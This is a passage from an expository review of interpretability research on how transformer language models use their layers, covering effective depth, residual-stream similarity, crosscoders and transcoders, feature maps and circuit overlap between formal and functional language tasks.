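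The direction of the contributions changed at the same depth. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream. A positive value suggests the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value that it erases something, and a value near zero that it writes something new. The values were positive for a short stretch near the bottom, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and became positive again around the middle. The change is clear, but the interpretation is rough, since a layer that writes a new feature while strengthening an old one also has a positive value.

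To find out which layers depend on which, the team skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers with the disturbance score that Zhang and colleagues used. They recorded the largest value across tokens and prompts so that a layer used only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers wrote. The effect on later layers was not as large when the skipped layer was in the second half, but the model's final prediction changed about as much as it did for first-half layers. The later layers therefore matter, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

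In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no influence on those later tokens, apart from a few near the very top. This is partly due to the architecture, because a layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and higher layers have fewer layers above them. But a layer just past the midpoint of this model still has almost 40 above it. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use. The logit lens supports this, since its readings began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth.

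Their most useful experiment for the proxy measured direct connections between layers. The team subtracted what one layer had written from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread any further, and measured how much that later layer's output changed. The effect was much stronger for a few pairs of layers than for the rest, and the paper notes that interacting layers "are not necessarily spatially close to each other". The architecture makes such long-range connections possible, and here they appear in a trained model. Many neighbouring layers in the second half, by contrast, barely interact.

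### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use more depth on problems with more steps, as they should if each step uses the result of the one before. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty ratings, and MQuAKE, whose questions link a known number of facts. For each difficulty level or number of facts, they took 20 examples and calculated a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In individual arithmetic problems, every number in the prompt stayed important until about the middle of the model, with no sign that the model handled later steps in later layers.

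This seems to conflict with Curth and colleagues' results on family stories, where the answers to short stories became readable several layers earlier in some of the larger models. But the measures differ, and a centre of mass can move only slightly even when part of the processing moves a lot. If 80% of the measured influence comes from processing that every problem needs, and the other 20% moves ten layers later on hard problems, the depth score rises by only two layers. A change that small would be easy to miss with 20 examples per level.

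The architecture doesn't force a model to use the same depth on every problem. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems and found that, in the examples they examined, the models used deeper layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly didn't have this effect. How models use depth may therefore depend a good deal on what they learn in pretraining.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Effective depth* means the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. The paper located it in three ways: where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the layer's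 top five words and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table shows the results on GSM8K for the instruction-trained models, with the share of all layers in brackets.

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine similarity | Lens divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
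| 32 billion | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same as models grow and that current models underuse their depth. The first conclusion holds fairly well for cosine similarity. The second depends heavily on how effective depth is defined. The 32-billion-parameter model has 17 layers left after its effective depth by one measure and three by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the effective depth measured by lens divergence is layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two benchmarks.

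Those benchmarks were HellaSwag and AIME24, a set of problems from a high-school maths contest. By the cosine measure, effective depth was greater on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models tested. In nine of the 12, it was no greater on the much harder AIME24 problems than on GSM8K, which supports the claim that models don't use more layers for harder problems. Effective depth also didn't increase in models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models reason better because they can work through more text rather than because they do more with each token.

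The same figures allow a small test of the proxy, since GSM8K and AIME24 are both maths while HellaSwag is about everyday scenes. The two maths benchmarks had the closest effective depths in five of the 12 models, hardly more than the four in which HellaSwag and AIME24 were closest. All three benchmarks tied in two models, and HellaSwag and GSM8K were closest in the remaining one. Effective depth marks a general change in how a model works rather than the location of a skill, so these results are only weak evidence against the proxy, but they don't support it either.

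### Why nearby layers look alike

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows that much of the similarity between nearby layers follows from the way the residual stream accumulates. So if the stream after layer 20 closely resembles the stream after layer 21 but not the stream after layer 5, that is limited evidence that layers 20 and 21 do related work, as the proxy would predict.

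They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of texts. In an idealised model, each layer adds something completely unrelated to what every other layer adds, and all the additions vary by the same amount. The stream after layer $m$ then contains everything in the stream after an earlier layer $\ell$, plus $m - \ell$ unrelated additions. Counting layers from 1, the definition of CKA gives

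$$\text{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\ell}{m}.$$

The streams after layers 39 and 40 therefore have a similarity of 0.975, and those after layers 20 and 40 have a similarity of 0.5, although no two layers in this model do similar things. Similarity between streams falls with the distance between layers even when how similar the layers are in function doesn't depend on distance.

Gahtan and colleagues summarise all the comparisons in one number, which they also call effective depth, although it measures something different from Hu and colleagues' version. It works out as 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. If all the streams were unrelated, it would equal the number of layers $L$. In the idealised model it is

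$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always below 2. A 64-layer model could therefore have an effective depth of less than 2 with every layer doing something unique, so a low value doesn't show that a model wastes its layers.

The team measured 16 language models on 10,000 passages. In 15 of them, effective depth was 20–44% below the idealised value, so the streams were even more alike than accumulation alone would make them. Gemma 3 12B was the exception, but it showed the same pattern once the team adjusted for tokens with unusually large vectors. Through further comparisons, the team traced most of the gap to correlations between what different layers add. Layers do tend to add somewhat similar things, but a high similarity between two streams greatly overstates how much their layers have in common.

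This affects the other similarity results too. The large middle group in Llama 2 13B comes from comparing accumulated streams, which could easily hide the change that Csordás and colleagues found by looking at what each layer adds. Lad and colleagues also used CKA and found blocks of similar layers in several models. Sharp boundaries between blocks are more informative than high similarity within them, because the idealised model predicts a smooth decline in similarity. But a single layer that writes an unusually large vector could also create a boundary by making all the streams after it look alike.

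### How finely depth can locate a function

The case for broad zones is fairly good because it has support beyond similarity. Deleting or moving the first layer ruins a model, but a model usually survives the same change to a middle layer. Around or somewhat above the midpoint, layers begin to strengthen what is in the residual stream instead of erasing it, and they begin to have little effect on later tokens. A capability that depends on layer 5 of an 80-layer model and one that depends on layer 70 probably involve different kinds of operation.

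There is also some evidence of gradual change within the zones. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the streams of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, which would be surprising if a model's middle layers all held the same information. Accumulation may also explain some of this. The difference between random and reverse order is further evidence that order matters over longer distances, especially for maths.

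Differences of a few layers within a zone are much harder to defend as evidence of functional distance. If a model performs a task almost as well after two layers are swapped, we can infer little about how two capabilities relate from one peaking at layer 14 and the other at layer 15. The layers may still do quite different things, in which case "layer 14" is a useful name for a particular set of weights, but its distance from layer 15 or 18 has no clear meaning.

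Researchers could test this by combining layer swaps with task profiles. Suppose naming capitals depends most on layer 14 of a 32-layer model. They could move that layer to position 18, check that the model still names capitals, and again remove each layer in turn. If the relocated layer still matters most, the function depends on its weights, and its original position was partly an accident of training. If position 14 matters most whichever layer occupies it, depth helps determine what a layer does. Repeating the test with official languages and chemical symbols would show whether related tasks also depend most on that layer after it moves.

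## Features that span several layers

Each depth profile so far has assigned a task to one or more layers. That makes most sense if each part of a computation fits inside a single layer, but this may not be the case. Many researchers describe what goes on inside a model in terms of *features*, and some features are present in most of a model's layers.

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a property of the text, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write an activation vector $h$ as a sum of such directions:

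$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. On any one text, $f_i$ is zero for most features. A model can have more features than its vectors have dimensions, in which case some of the directions overlap.

Sparse autoencoders, which Diera and Scherp used in their study of word relations, find these directions without a list of properties to look for. An encoder turns an activation vector into feature strengths, which a training penalty keeps mostly at zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them. This gives an estimate of the model's features, which can be poor. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder may split one feature into several. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

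### One set of features for the whole stack

A standard sparse autoencoder covers a single layer, so separate autoencoders learn the same feature again at each layer where it stays in the residual stream. Suppose features A and B are in the stream from layer 10 to layer 14, and the MLPs in layers 12 and 13 combine them into feature C, which also stays until layer 14. Separate autoencoders would find A and B five times each and C three times, for a total of 13 features instead of three. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues use an example like this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to motivate the *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features for many layers. They present their results as preliminary.

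A crosscoder adds up evidence from all the layers to decide how active each feature is, then rebuilds each layer's activations with a separate decoder:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\ell}.$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each feature has one strength across all layers but a different decoder vector for each layer. The norm (length) of that vector measures how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that layer, so the norms form the feature's depth profile.

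The training penalty could bias these profiles. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each feature's strength by the sum of its norms over the layers, so a feature with a norm of 1 in four layers receives the same penalty as four equally active single-layer features with the same norm. If they had used the square root of the summed squares, the shared feature would have received only half that penalty. Their penalty doesn't favour features that span several layers, but the limit on the number of features still does, because merging copies of a feature leaves room for others.

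In one study, researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and plotted the norms of 50 randomly chosen features across the layers. Most features peaked at a particular layer. The norm sometimes dropped suddenly on either side of the peak but more often declined gradually, and many features had substantial norms in most or all layers. The researchers also restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers and varied the window's width from one layer to the whole model. Performance improved fairly steadily as the window widened, with no obvious width at which to stop. If features typically spanned about four layers, we would expect a window of that width to give most of the benefit.

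A feature that spans several layers does not belong to any single one. Its peak is still well defined, but two features that peak at layers 6 and 12 may both be present, and available to later computations, from layer 4 to layer 16.

### Built together or built once

A wide profile could mean that several layers construct a feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two successive layers can act almost like parallel branches, since both add to the same residual stream. They also note that a model with more layers than a computation needs might well split one step between two layers. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, cites evidence that models with the same number of parameters perform about equally well over a wide range of shapes, from narrow and deep to wide and shallow. If a shallower model can perform as well, the deeper one may have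 more layers than it needs.

A wide profile could also come from a feature that one layer writes and later layers carry or amplify. Lindsey and colleagues consider their profiles compatible with both joint construction and amplification. Suppose the norm is 0.5 after layer 6 and 1.0 after layer 7. Each layer might have contributed half of the feature independently, or layer 7 might have detected what layer 6 wrote and doubled it. Removing layer 6's contribution would distinguish the two cases, because it would leave half the feature in the first and none of it in the second.

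The shape of a feature's profile across layers can help show whether the feature simply persists after it is written. The residual stream's norm generally grows with depth, and the team rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, so a feature that later layers leave unchanged will shrink relative to the rest of the stream. If the norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ell}$, a feature written at layer 4 has half its original relative size by layer 16. Persistence alone can therefore produce a sudden start and a slow decline. A slow rise needs another explanation, such as later layers adding to the feature, or earlier layers containing related information that the crosscoder counts as a weak form of it.

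Direction provides better evidence, because a vector that the stream simply carries keeps its direction. Most of the crosscoder's features changed direction substantially from layer to layer, even where their norms stayed high, though they were still much more stable than expected by chance. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does more than pass these features along. In a separate experiment on the input and output of an MLP block, they found many features that appeared in both, often pointing in quite different directions. They suggest that MLPs relay many features without transforming them in any complicated way, but write them in a new direction.

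The drift may also arise because a crosscoder treats activity in different layers as one feature if it occurs on the same pieces of text. If an early layer marks the word "Copenhagen" and a later one marks "capital of Denmark" whenever that word appears, the crosscoder could merge the two into a single feature with a changing direction. Yet recognising a name and recalling a fact about it are different steps. A wide profile can therefore combine layers building a feature together, layers passing it along, and separate computations that happen to occur on the same text.

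### Seven steps or one

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show how much a feature's apparent depth can depend on the tool. They used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their features describe what the block computes. A per-layer transcoder covers one block. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature takes its input from one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

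$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features that take their input from layer $\ell'$. These features also varied in how far their outputs extended. Some contributed mainly to one or a few layers, some contributed to layers all the way to the end of the model, and most fell in between.

The team then traced which features influence which others on particular prompts, such as the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the trace contained a path of length seven of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With the cross-layer transcoder, all of them collapsed into features at layer 1. On average, paths from the input to the output were 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

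The same model, on the same prompt, appears to handle "Copenhagen" at a series of depths in the per-layer trace but only at the bottom in the cross-layer trace. The cross-layer trace is shorter and easier to follow, and its depth is arguably more useful if the later layers only amplify the name. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can hide real computation. In the per-layer trace, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through further layers, which the cross-layer trace doesn't show. If the model works that way, placing everything to do with Copenhagen at layer 1 leaves out part of how it reaches the answer.

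Training may encourage a cross-layer transcoder to omit intermediate steps. Suppose a model computes one feature at layer 2 and uses it to compute another at layer 8. If the second feature is predictable from the residual stream at layer 2, the transcoder can reproduce both layers' outputs with a single early feature, and the sparsity penalty favours that solution. A forum post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, reports that in a toy model with a known circuit, the transcoder replaced a deep circuit of several steps with a sum of shallow ones, and that common sparsity penalties could favour the replacement. The post gives only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models.

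Ameisen and colleagues tested their traces by changing activations in the model and in the version rebuilt from transcoder features. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The method is therefore least reliable for interactions between distant layers, which matter most for deciding whether depth separates functions.

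The broad pattern across depth is less controversial. Features that respond to specific words are common in early layers, more abstract features in middle layers, and features that promote specific next words in late layers. This pattern resembles the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. In both, depth corresponds to the type of operation and not to the subject.

### Grouping features by what they respond to

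If related features lie at similar depths, groups of features with similar functions should each occupy a narrow band of layers. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a test in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, although they built their map for other purposes, including studying hallucination and making comparisons with the human brain. They ran Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, on a large collection of benchmarks and recorded how strongly each sparse-autoencoder feature responded to each sentence of the answers. They discarded features that were rarely active or responded too broadly, keeping 25,968 of about 426,000, and sorted these into 270 groups with similar responses.

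One illustrated group of features, labelled "contradiction analysis", responds when one statement contradicts another. The features come from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15, at depths between 16% and 60% of the model.

Layer did play a small part in the grouping. The cost of putting feature $j$, from layer $\ell_j$, into group $p$ was

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|,$$

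where $z_j$ describes the feature's responses, $\mu_p$ is the group's average and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the group's features in layer $\ell$. The last term adds 0.01 for each layer of average distance. Suppose a feature has a similarity of 0.60 to a group ten layers away and 0.52 to a group one layer away. The costs are 0.50 and 0.49, so the feature joins the nearer group even though its responses fit the other one better. Functional similarity usually matters more, but the groups are probably somewhat narrower than they would be without this term.

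To check that the groups were coherent, the team took the ten texts that activated each group most and used a separate model to measure how similar those texts were. The average similarity was 0.638 within groups and 0.433 between them. These figures compare only the texts, so they support the groups' labels but can't show that features from layers 4 and 15 work together. A group that responds to algebra will have similar top texts because algebra problems look alike, and a single feature could pass the same test.

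The map also links groups to 45 broader capabilities, and some related capabilities share many groups. For example, code generation and programming have the same five top groups in Gemma-2-2B. However, half of each link's score comes from the similarity between written descriptions of the capability and the group, so capabilities with similar descriptions tend to share groups whatever the model does.

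### How wide is a wide group?

The spread of the contradiction group looks like evidence against the proxy, but it needs a baseline. If a group's $n$ features came at random from 26 equally represented layers, the expected number of layers with at least one of them would be

$$26\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{25}{26}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The groups contain between 19 and 577 features, with a median of 82. A group of median size would cover about 25 layers by chance, and even the smallest would cover about 14. The contradiction group covers seven. If the list of layers is complete and the retained features are spread fairly evenly over the model, this group is much more concentrated than expected by chance.

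The example offers some support for the claim that related features lie at similar depths, though "similar" here covers a range of 12 layers. It is only one group, chosen for illustration, and part of the concentration may come from the distance term in the grouping. The team's summary of the groups gives the number of features in each but not their layers. Applying the formula to all 270, after regrouping without the distance term, would be a much better test.

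The most serious objection to reading the spread as distributed computation is that the map may count one computation several times, because it uses a separate autoencoder for each layer's residual stream. If layer 4 writes a contradiction feature that stays in the stream until layer 7, four autoencoders can each find it. The four copies respond to the same sentences, so the method will tend to group them together. Because the copies are in neighbouring layers, they could also create part of the apparent concentration.

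The gaps in the group's range are ambiguous. They might mean that layers 11, 13 and 15 do something new, but a persisting feature could also be missing from layers 8 to 10 because it failed the activity filter, because the autoencoders there split it up, or because its copies joined another group.

When Sun, Lu and colleagues suppressed the groups most strongly linked to a capability, the probability of correct answers fell more than when they suppressed unrelated groups, which is evidence that the groups affect the output. But each intervention changed a group's features in all their layers together, so it can't show which layers caused the drop. Suppressing the contradiction group one layer at a time would give better evidence of that. If the features at layers 5 to 7 are only copies of what layer 4 wrote, removing layer 4's contribution should make them disappear, while removing the MLP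 outputs of layers 5 to 7 should barely affect them. If those layers help to build the feature, removing their outputs should weaken it even when layer 4's contribution is intact.

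## Circuits for ten language and reasoning tasks

Depth profiles and groups of features compare tasks indirectly. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLP blocks that a model relies on for a task, along with the connections between them, so researchers can compare two tasks directly by counting the parts their circuits share. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) makes this comparison for ten tasks in five language models.

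Their question came from neuroscience. Many researchers believe that the brain has a *language network*, a set of regions that respond to language but not to maths, music or computer code. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished *formal* linguistic competence, which means getting the form of language right, from *functional* competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. They suggested that language models might get better at functional tasks if different parts of the model handled the two kinds of competence. Hanna and colleagues tested whether ordinary training had already produced such a division, using five tasks of each kind:

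| Task | Kind | Example prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | "Maria said that" | "she" |
| Negative polarity items | Formal | "The customer that the managers liked has" | "never", not "ever" |
| Hypernymy | Formal | "Roses are a type of" | "flower" |
| Wug test (plurals of invented words) | Formal | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" | "trults" |
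| Indirect object identification | Functional | After naming Alice and Bob: "Alice gave a bottle of water to" | "Bob" |
| Entity tracking | Functional | After listing what is in each box: "Box F contains the" | "apple" |
| Coloured objects | Functional | After describing objects on a table: "What color is the textbook?" | "orange" |
| Greater-than | Functional | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" | Any number from 43 to 99 |
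| Country-capital | Functional | "France, whose capital," | "Paris" |

The tasks also included the reverse of the last one, naming a country given its capital. The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and OLMo 7B, none of them instruction-tuned.

### Scoring every connection

The method treats each attention head and MLP block as a node and draws an edge from it to every later component that could read its output from the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, so its graph has more than half a million edges.

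To find out which edges matter, the team paired each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" instead of "The keys on the cabinet". They measured performance on this task as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Testing an edge directly would mean replacing its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt and seeing how much performance fell, which would require a separate run of the model for every edge.

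*Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. If $z_u$ is component $u$'s output on the original prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one, and $m$ the performance measure, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u,v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v_{\text{in}}} m.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{v_{\text{in}}} m$ describes how performance responds to small changes in $v$'s input. Suppose outputs have two dimensions, and corruption changes $u$'s output by 2 in the first and −1 in the second. If performance rises by 0.1 per unit in the first dimension and 0.4 per unit in the second, the estimated change in performance is (2 × 0.1) + (−1 × 0.4) = −0.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every edge.

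The formula assumes that performance changes linearly, but the gradient can be almost zero at the original prompt even when a larger change would affect performance a lot. Hanna and colleagues therefore used a variant that also computes the gradient at points between the original and corrupted inputs. They ranked edges by the absolute value of the estimate, because an edge that makes the right answer less likely is also part of how the model handles the task.

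### Why the circuits stop at 85%

The ranking doesn't determine where a circuit should end. To choose a cut-off, the team kept the original signals on the highest-ranked edges and put corrupted signals on all the others. If $m_C$ is performance in this condition, $m$ the full model's performance and $m_\emptyset$ its performance when everything is corrupted, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

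For example, if the full model scores 0.80, the corrupted model −0.70 and the circuit 0.575, the faithfulness is 1.275 / 1.50, or 85%. The team used 85% as its threshold and looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reached it. Reaching 100% would have required adding many edges with very small effects.

A fixed level of faithfulness produces circuits of different sizes. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, compared with 3.00% for coloured objects. This affects the intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. If the circuits have $n_1$ and $n_2$ edges and share $s$ of them,

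$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s}.$$

Even if the circuit for coloured objects contained every edge of the agreement circuit, the IoU would be only about 0.24.

Circuits can also be compared by *cross-task faithfulness*, which is $F$ calculated as before, but with the circuit for one task used to perform another. Two circuits of 100 edges that share only five have an IoU of 0.03, but each might perform the other's task fairly well if those five edges contribute most of the performance on both tasks. Two that share 90 edges have an IoU of 0.82, but one could still fail at the other's task if it lacks the only edge that carries whether the subject is singular or plural.

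### Close relatives and broad families

The median IoU over all pairs of tasks was 0.11. The table shows how IoU varied between groups. It also converts IoU into the share of each circuit's edges that the other circuit contains, assuming both circuits are the same size.

| Tasks compared | IoU | Shared edges if sizes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Country-capital and its reverse | 0.43 | 60% |
| Indirect objects, entity tracking and coloured objects (average) | 0.27 | 43% |
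| Two formal tasks (median) | 0.15 | 26% |
| Two functional tasks (median) | 0.11 | 20% |
| One formal and one functional task (median) | 0.11 | 20% |

Almost all of these overlaps are larger than the IoU of about 0.01 expected for two circuits that each contain a random 2% of the edges. But the proxy requires related tasks to overlap more than unrelated ones, and being in the same broad family made little difference. The circuits for naming a capital and naming its country, which are nearly the same task, overlapped far more.

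Hanna and colleagues suggest that the three tasks in the second row overlap because they all involve keeping track of a situation. A simpler possibility is that the answer to each is already in the prompt, so the model has to find and copy it. They also tested Echo, a task in which the model sees four random tokens and must repeat the last one. Echo has no situation to track, yet its circuit overlapped slightly more with these three tasks than with most others. This suggests that copying is part of the explanation, though Echo also overlapped with hypernymy, where the answer isn't in the prompt, perhaps partly because hypernymy has a large circuit.

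The circuit the team found for simple arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", in Llama 3 8B didn't overlap especially strongly with the circuit for greater-than, although both tasks require the model to work with the size of numbers. When the team clustered the ten main tasks and the reversed capital task by how much their circuits overlapped, greater-than was grouped with subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items and the wug test.

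The functional prompts are written in English, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of each circuit was also in another. Large circuits tended to cover small ones regardless of family, but functional circuits didn't generally contain formal ones. Although Arithmetic and Echo use no sentences, their average IoU with the formal tasks was still 0.09.

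### An MLP backbone through the whole model

Circuits for unrelated tasks might overlap because the tasks all need the same early processing. The first layers could assemble tokens into words, and separate parts of the model could then handle things such as grammar and facts. If so, most shared components would be in the early layers, and depth would help distinguish them from task-specific ones.

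The circuits don't support this picture. The team took the components and edges that appeared in every task's circuit and averaged the results over the models. Every circuit included every MLP block, and the great majority of the shared edges linked one MLP block to another, although there are many more attention heads. These edges began and ended at layers throughout the model. Hanna and colleagues call the shared network an "MLP backbone".

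The shared edges are stronger evidence than the shared blocks. A block belongs to a circuit if even one of its edges does, and an MLP block in Llama 3 8B has about 1,000 possible edges. A random 0.7% of all edges would include about seven for each block, so nearly every block would appear in every circuit by chance. The same edge is extremely unlikely to appear in every circuit by chance, so the shared edges between MLP blocks at all depths show that processing shared by unrelated tasks is not confined to the early layers.

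This seriously weakens the second half of the proxy claim, that computations at similar depths are related. Naming a capital and choosing a pronoun both rely on MLP blocks near the bottom, in the middle and near the top. The fact that two tasks use the same block at layer 12 is therefore little reason to think the tasks are related.

The backbone accounts for less of the overlap than one might expect. When Hanna and colleagues excluded it, the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same pairs of tasks still overlapped most. They also report that the exclusion cut each circuit to half its size or less. Those edges can't all have been common to every circuit, because then every pair would have had an IoU of at least one-third:

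$$\frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s} \;\ge\; \frac{b}{2b + 2b - b} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Here $b$ is the number of common edges, and each circuit has at most $2b$ edges. The team may have removed every edge attached to an MLP block, whether or not all the circuits used it. If so, the remaining connections between heads overlapped almost as much as the full circuits. That would fit poorly with the paper's statement that the backbone drives most of the overlap.

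Two tasks can also use the same MLP block for different purposes, since an edge counts as shared if it matters for both tasks, whatever information it carries. When the team repeated the analysis on individual entries of each component's output vector, they found low overlap between nearly all tasks. The paper calls these entries neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream. A later study of 46 tasks compares the neurons inside MLP blocks instead.

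The team also ran the analysis on whole components instead of edges. These circuits included about 25% of the model on average, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.14. The same IoU can therefore mean very different things for edges and for whole components.

### Running one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks better than overlap did. The median was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two conditions that paired a formal task with a functional one. All four medians are far below the 0.85 or more that a circuit achieves on its own task, so most circuits performed poorly on other tasks.

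The pattern across tasks was clearer when the team clustered them by which circuits could perform them. All five formal tasks fell into one cluster, greater-than and the three situation tasks into another, and the two capital tasks into a third. The formal tasks separated even more clearly with circuits made of whole components or of individual output entries. In the whole-component version, the circuits for subject-verb agreement and negative polarity items performed relatively well on each other's tasks, on the wug test and on gendered pronouns.

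Hanna and colleagues argue that this measure deserves as much trust as overlap, because IoU gives a crucial edge the same weight as a marginal one. Comparing the edges' estimated effects directly worked poorly in pilot tests, giving nearly the same similarity for every pair of circuits, and attribution patching is better at ranking edges than at measuring how much each one matters. Hanna and colleagues also cite a parallel in psychology, where researchers infer that two tasks share mental resources if people do worse when performing both at once.

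The published version, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026), concludes that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, even if some tasks don't strictly need all of them. This is reasonable, but other features of the tasks could contribute. Several of the formal tasks require one word to match another in number or gender, so their circuits might work on one another's tasks because they all handle agreement. Hypernymy doesn't involve agreement but still clustered with the formal tasks, which is some evidence that the grouping extends beyond agreement. But the hypernymy circuit is also large, and some of the larger circuits performed best on other tasks.

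### Different types of agreement

A narrower study of grammar allows a better test of whether overlap rises with similarity. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2026) compared the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. BLiMP sorts them into 12 categories, three of which concern agreement: between determiners and nouns ("this book"), subjects and verbs, and anaphors and the words they refer to ("the girl … herself").

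For each phenomenon, the researchers gave each model 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They treated each coordinate at each layer as a separate *unit*. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 2,560 coordinates each, so it has about 87,000 units. They used a statistical test to select the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence.

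Selecting units separately from each half of the sentences for a phenomenon gave two sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. In a control where both groups of sentences were grammatical, the overlap was 1%, as expected by chance. The units thus respond consistently to particular grammatical contrasts. The next table shows the average overlap between different phenomena, as a percentage of the selected units.

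| Type of agreement | Within the same type | With other types of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject-verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

More closely related pairs share more units in every row. These percentages aren't IoU values, but a 23% overlap between sets of equal size corresponds to an IoU of about 0.13, close to the 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found between formal tasks. Other categories were much less coherent than agreement. Phenomena involving quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with each other and 3.0% with those in other categories, so phenomena in the same linguistic category don't necessarily share components.

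However, when Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning but keep it grammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This is more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the common units may respond to changes in words generally, not just to grammar.

The paper reports that the pattern also holds in Russian and Chinese, based on tests with Gemma. The Russian results fit this pattern, though less clearly than the English ones. In Chinese, however, agreement between nouns and classifiers (words used when counting things) shared 0.5% of its units with other types of agreement and 2.1% with non-agreement phenomena. The Chinese results therefore offer little support for a common set of agreement units, although phenomena within each type did overlap.

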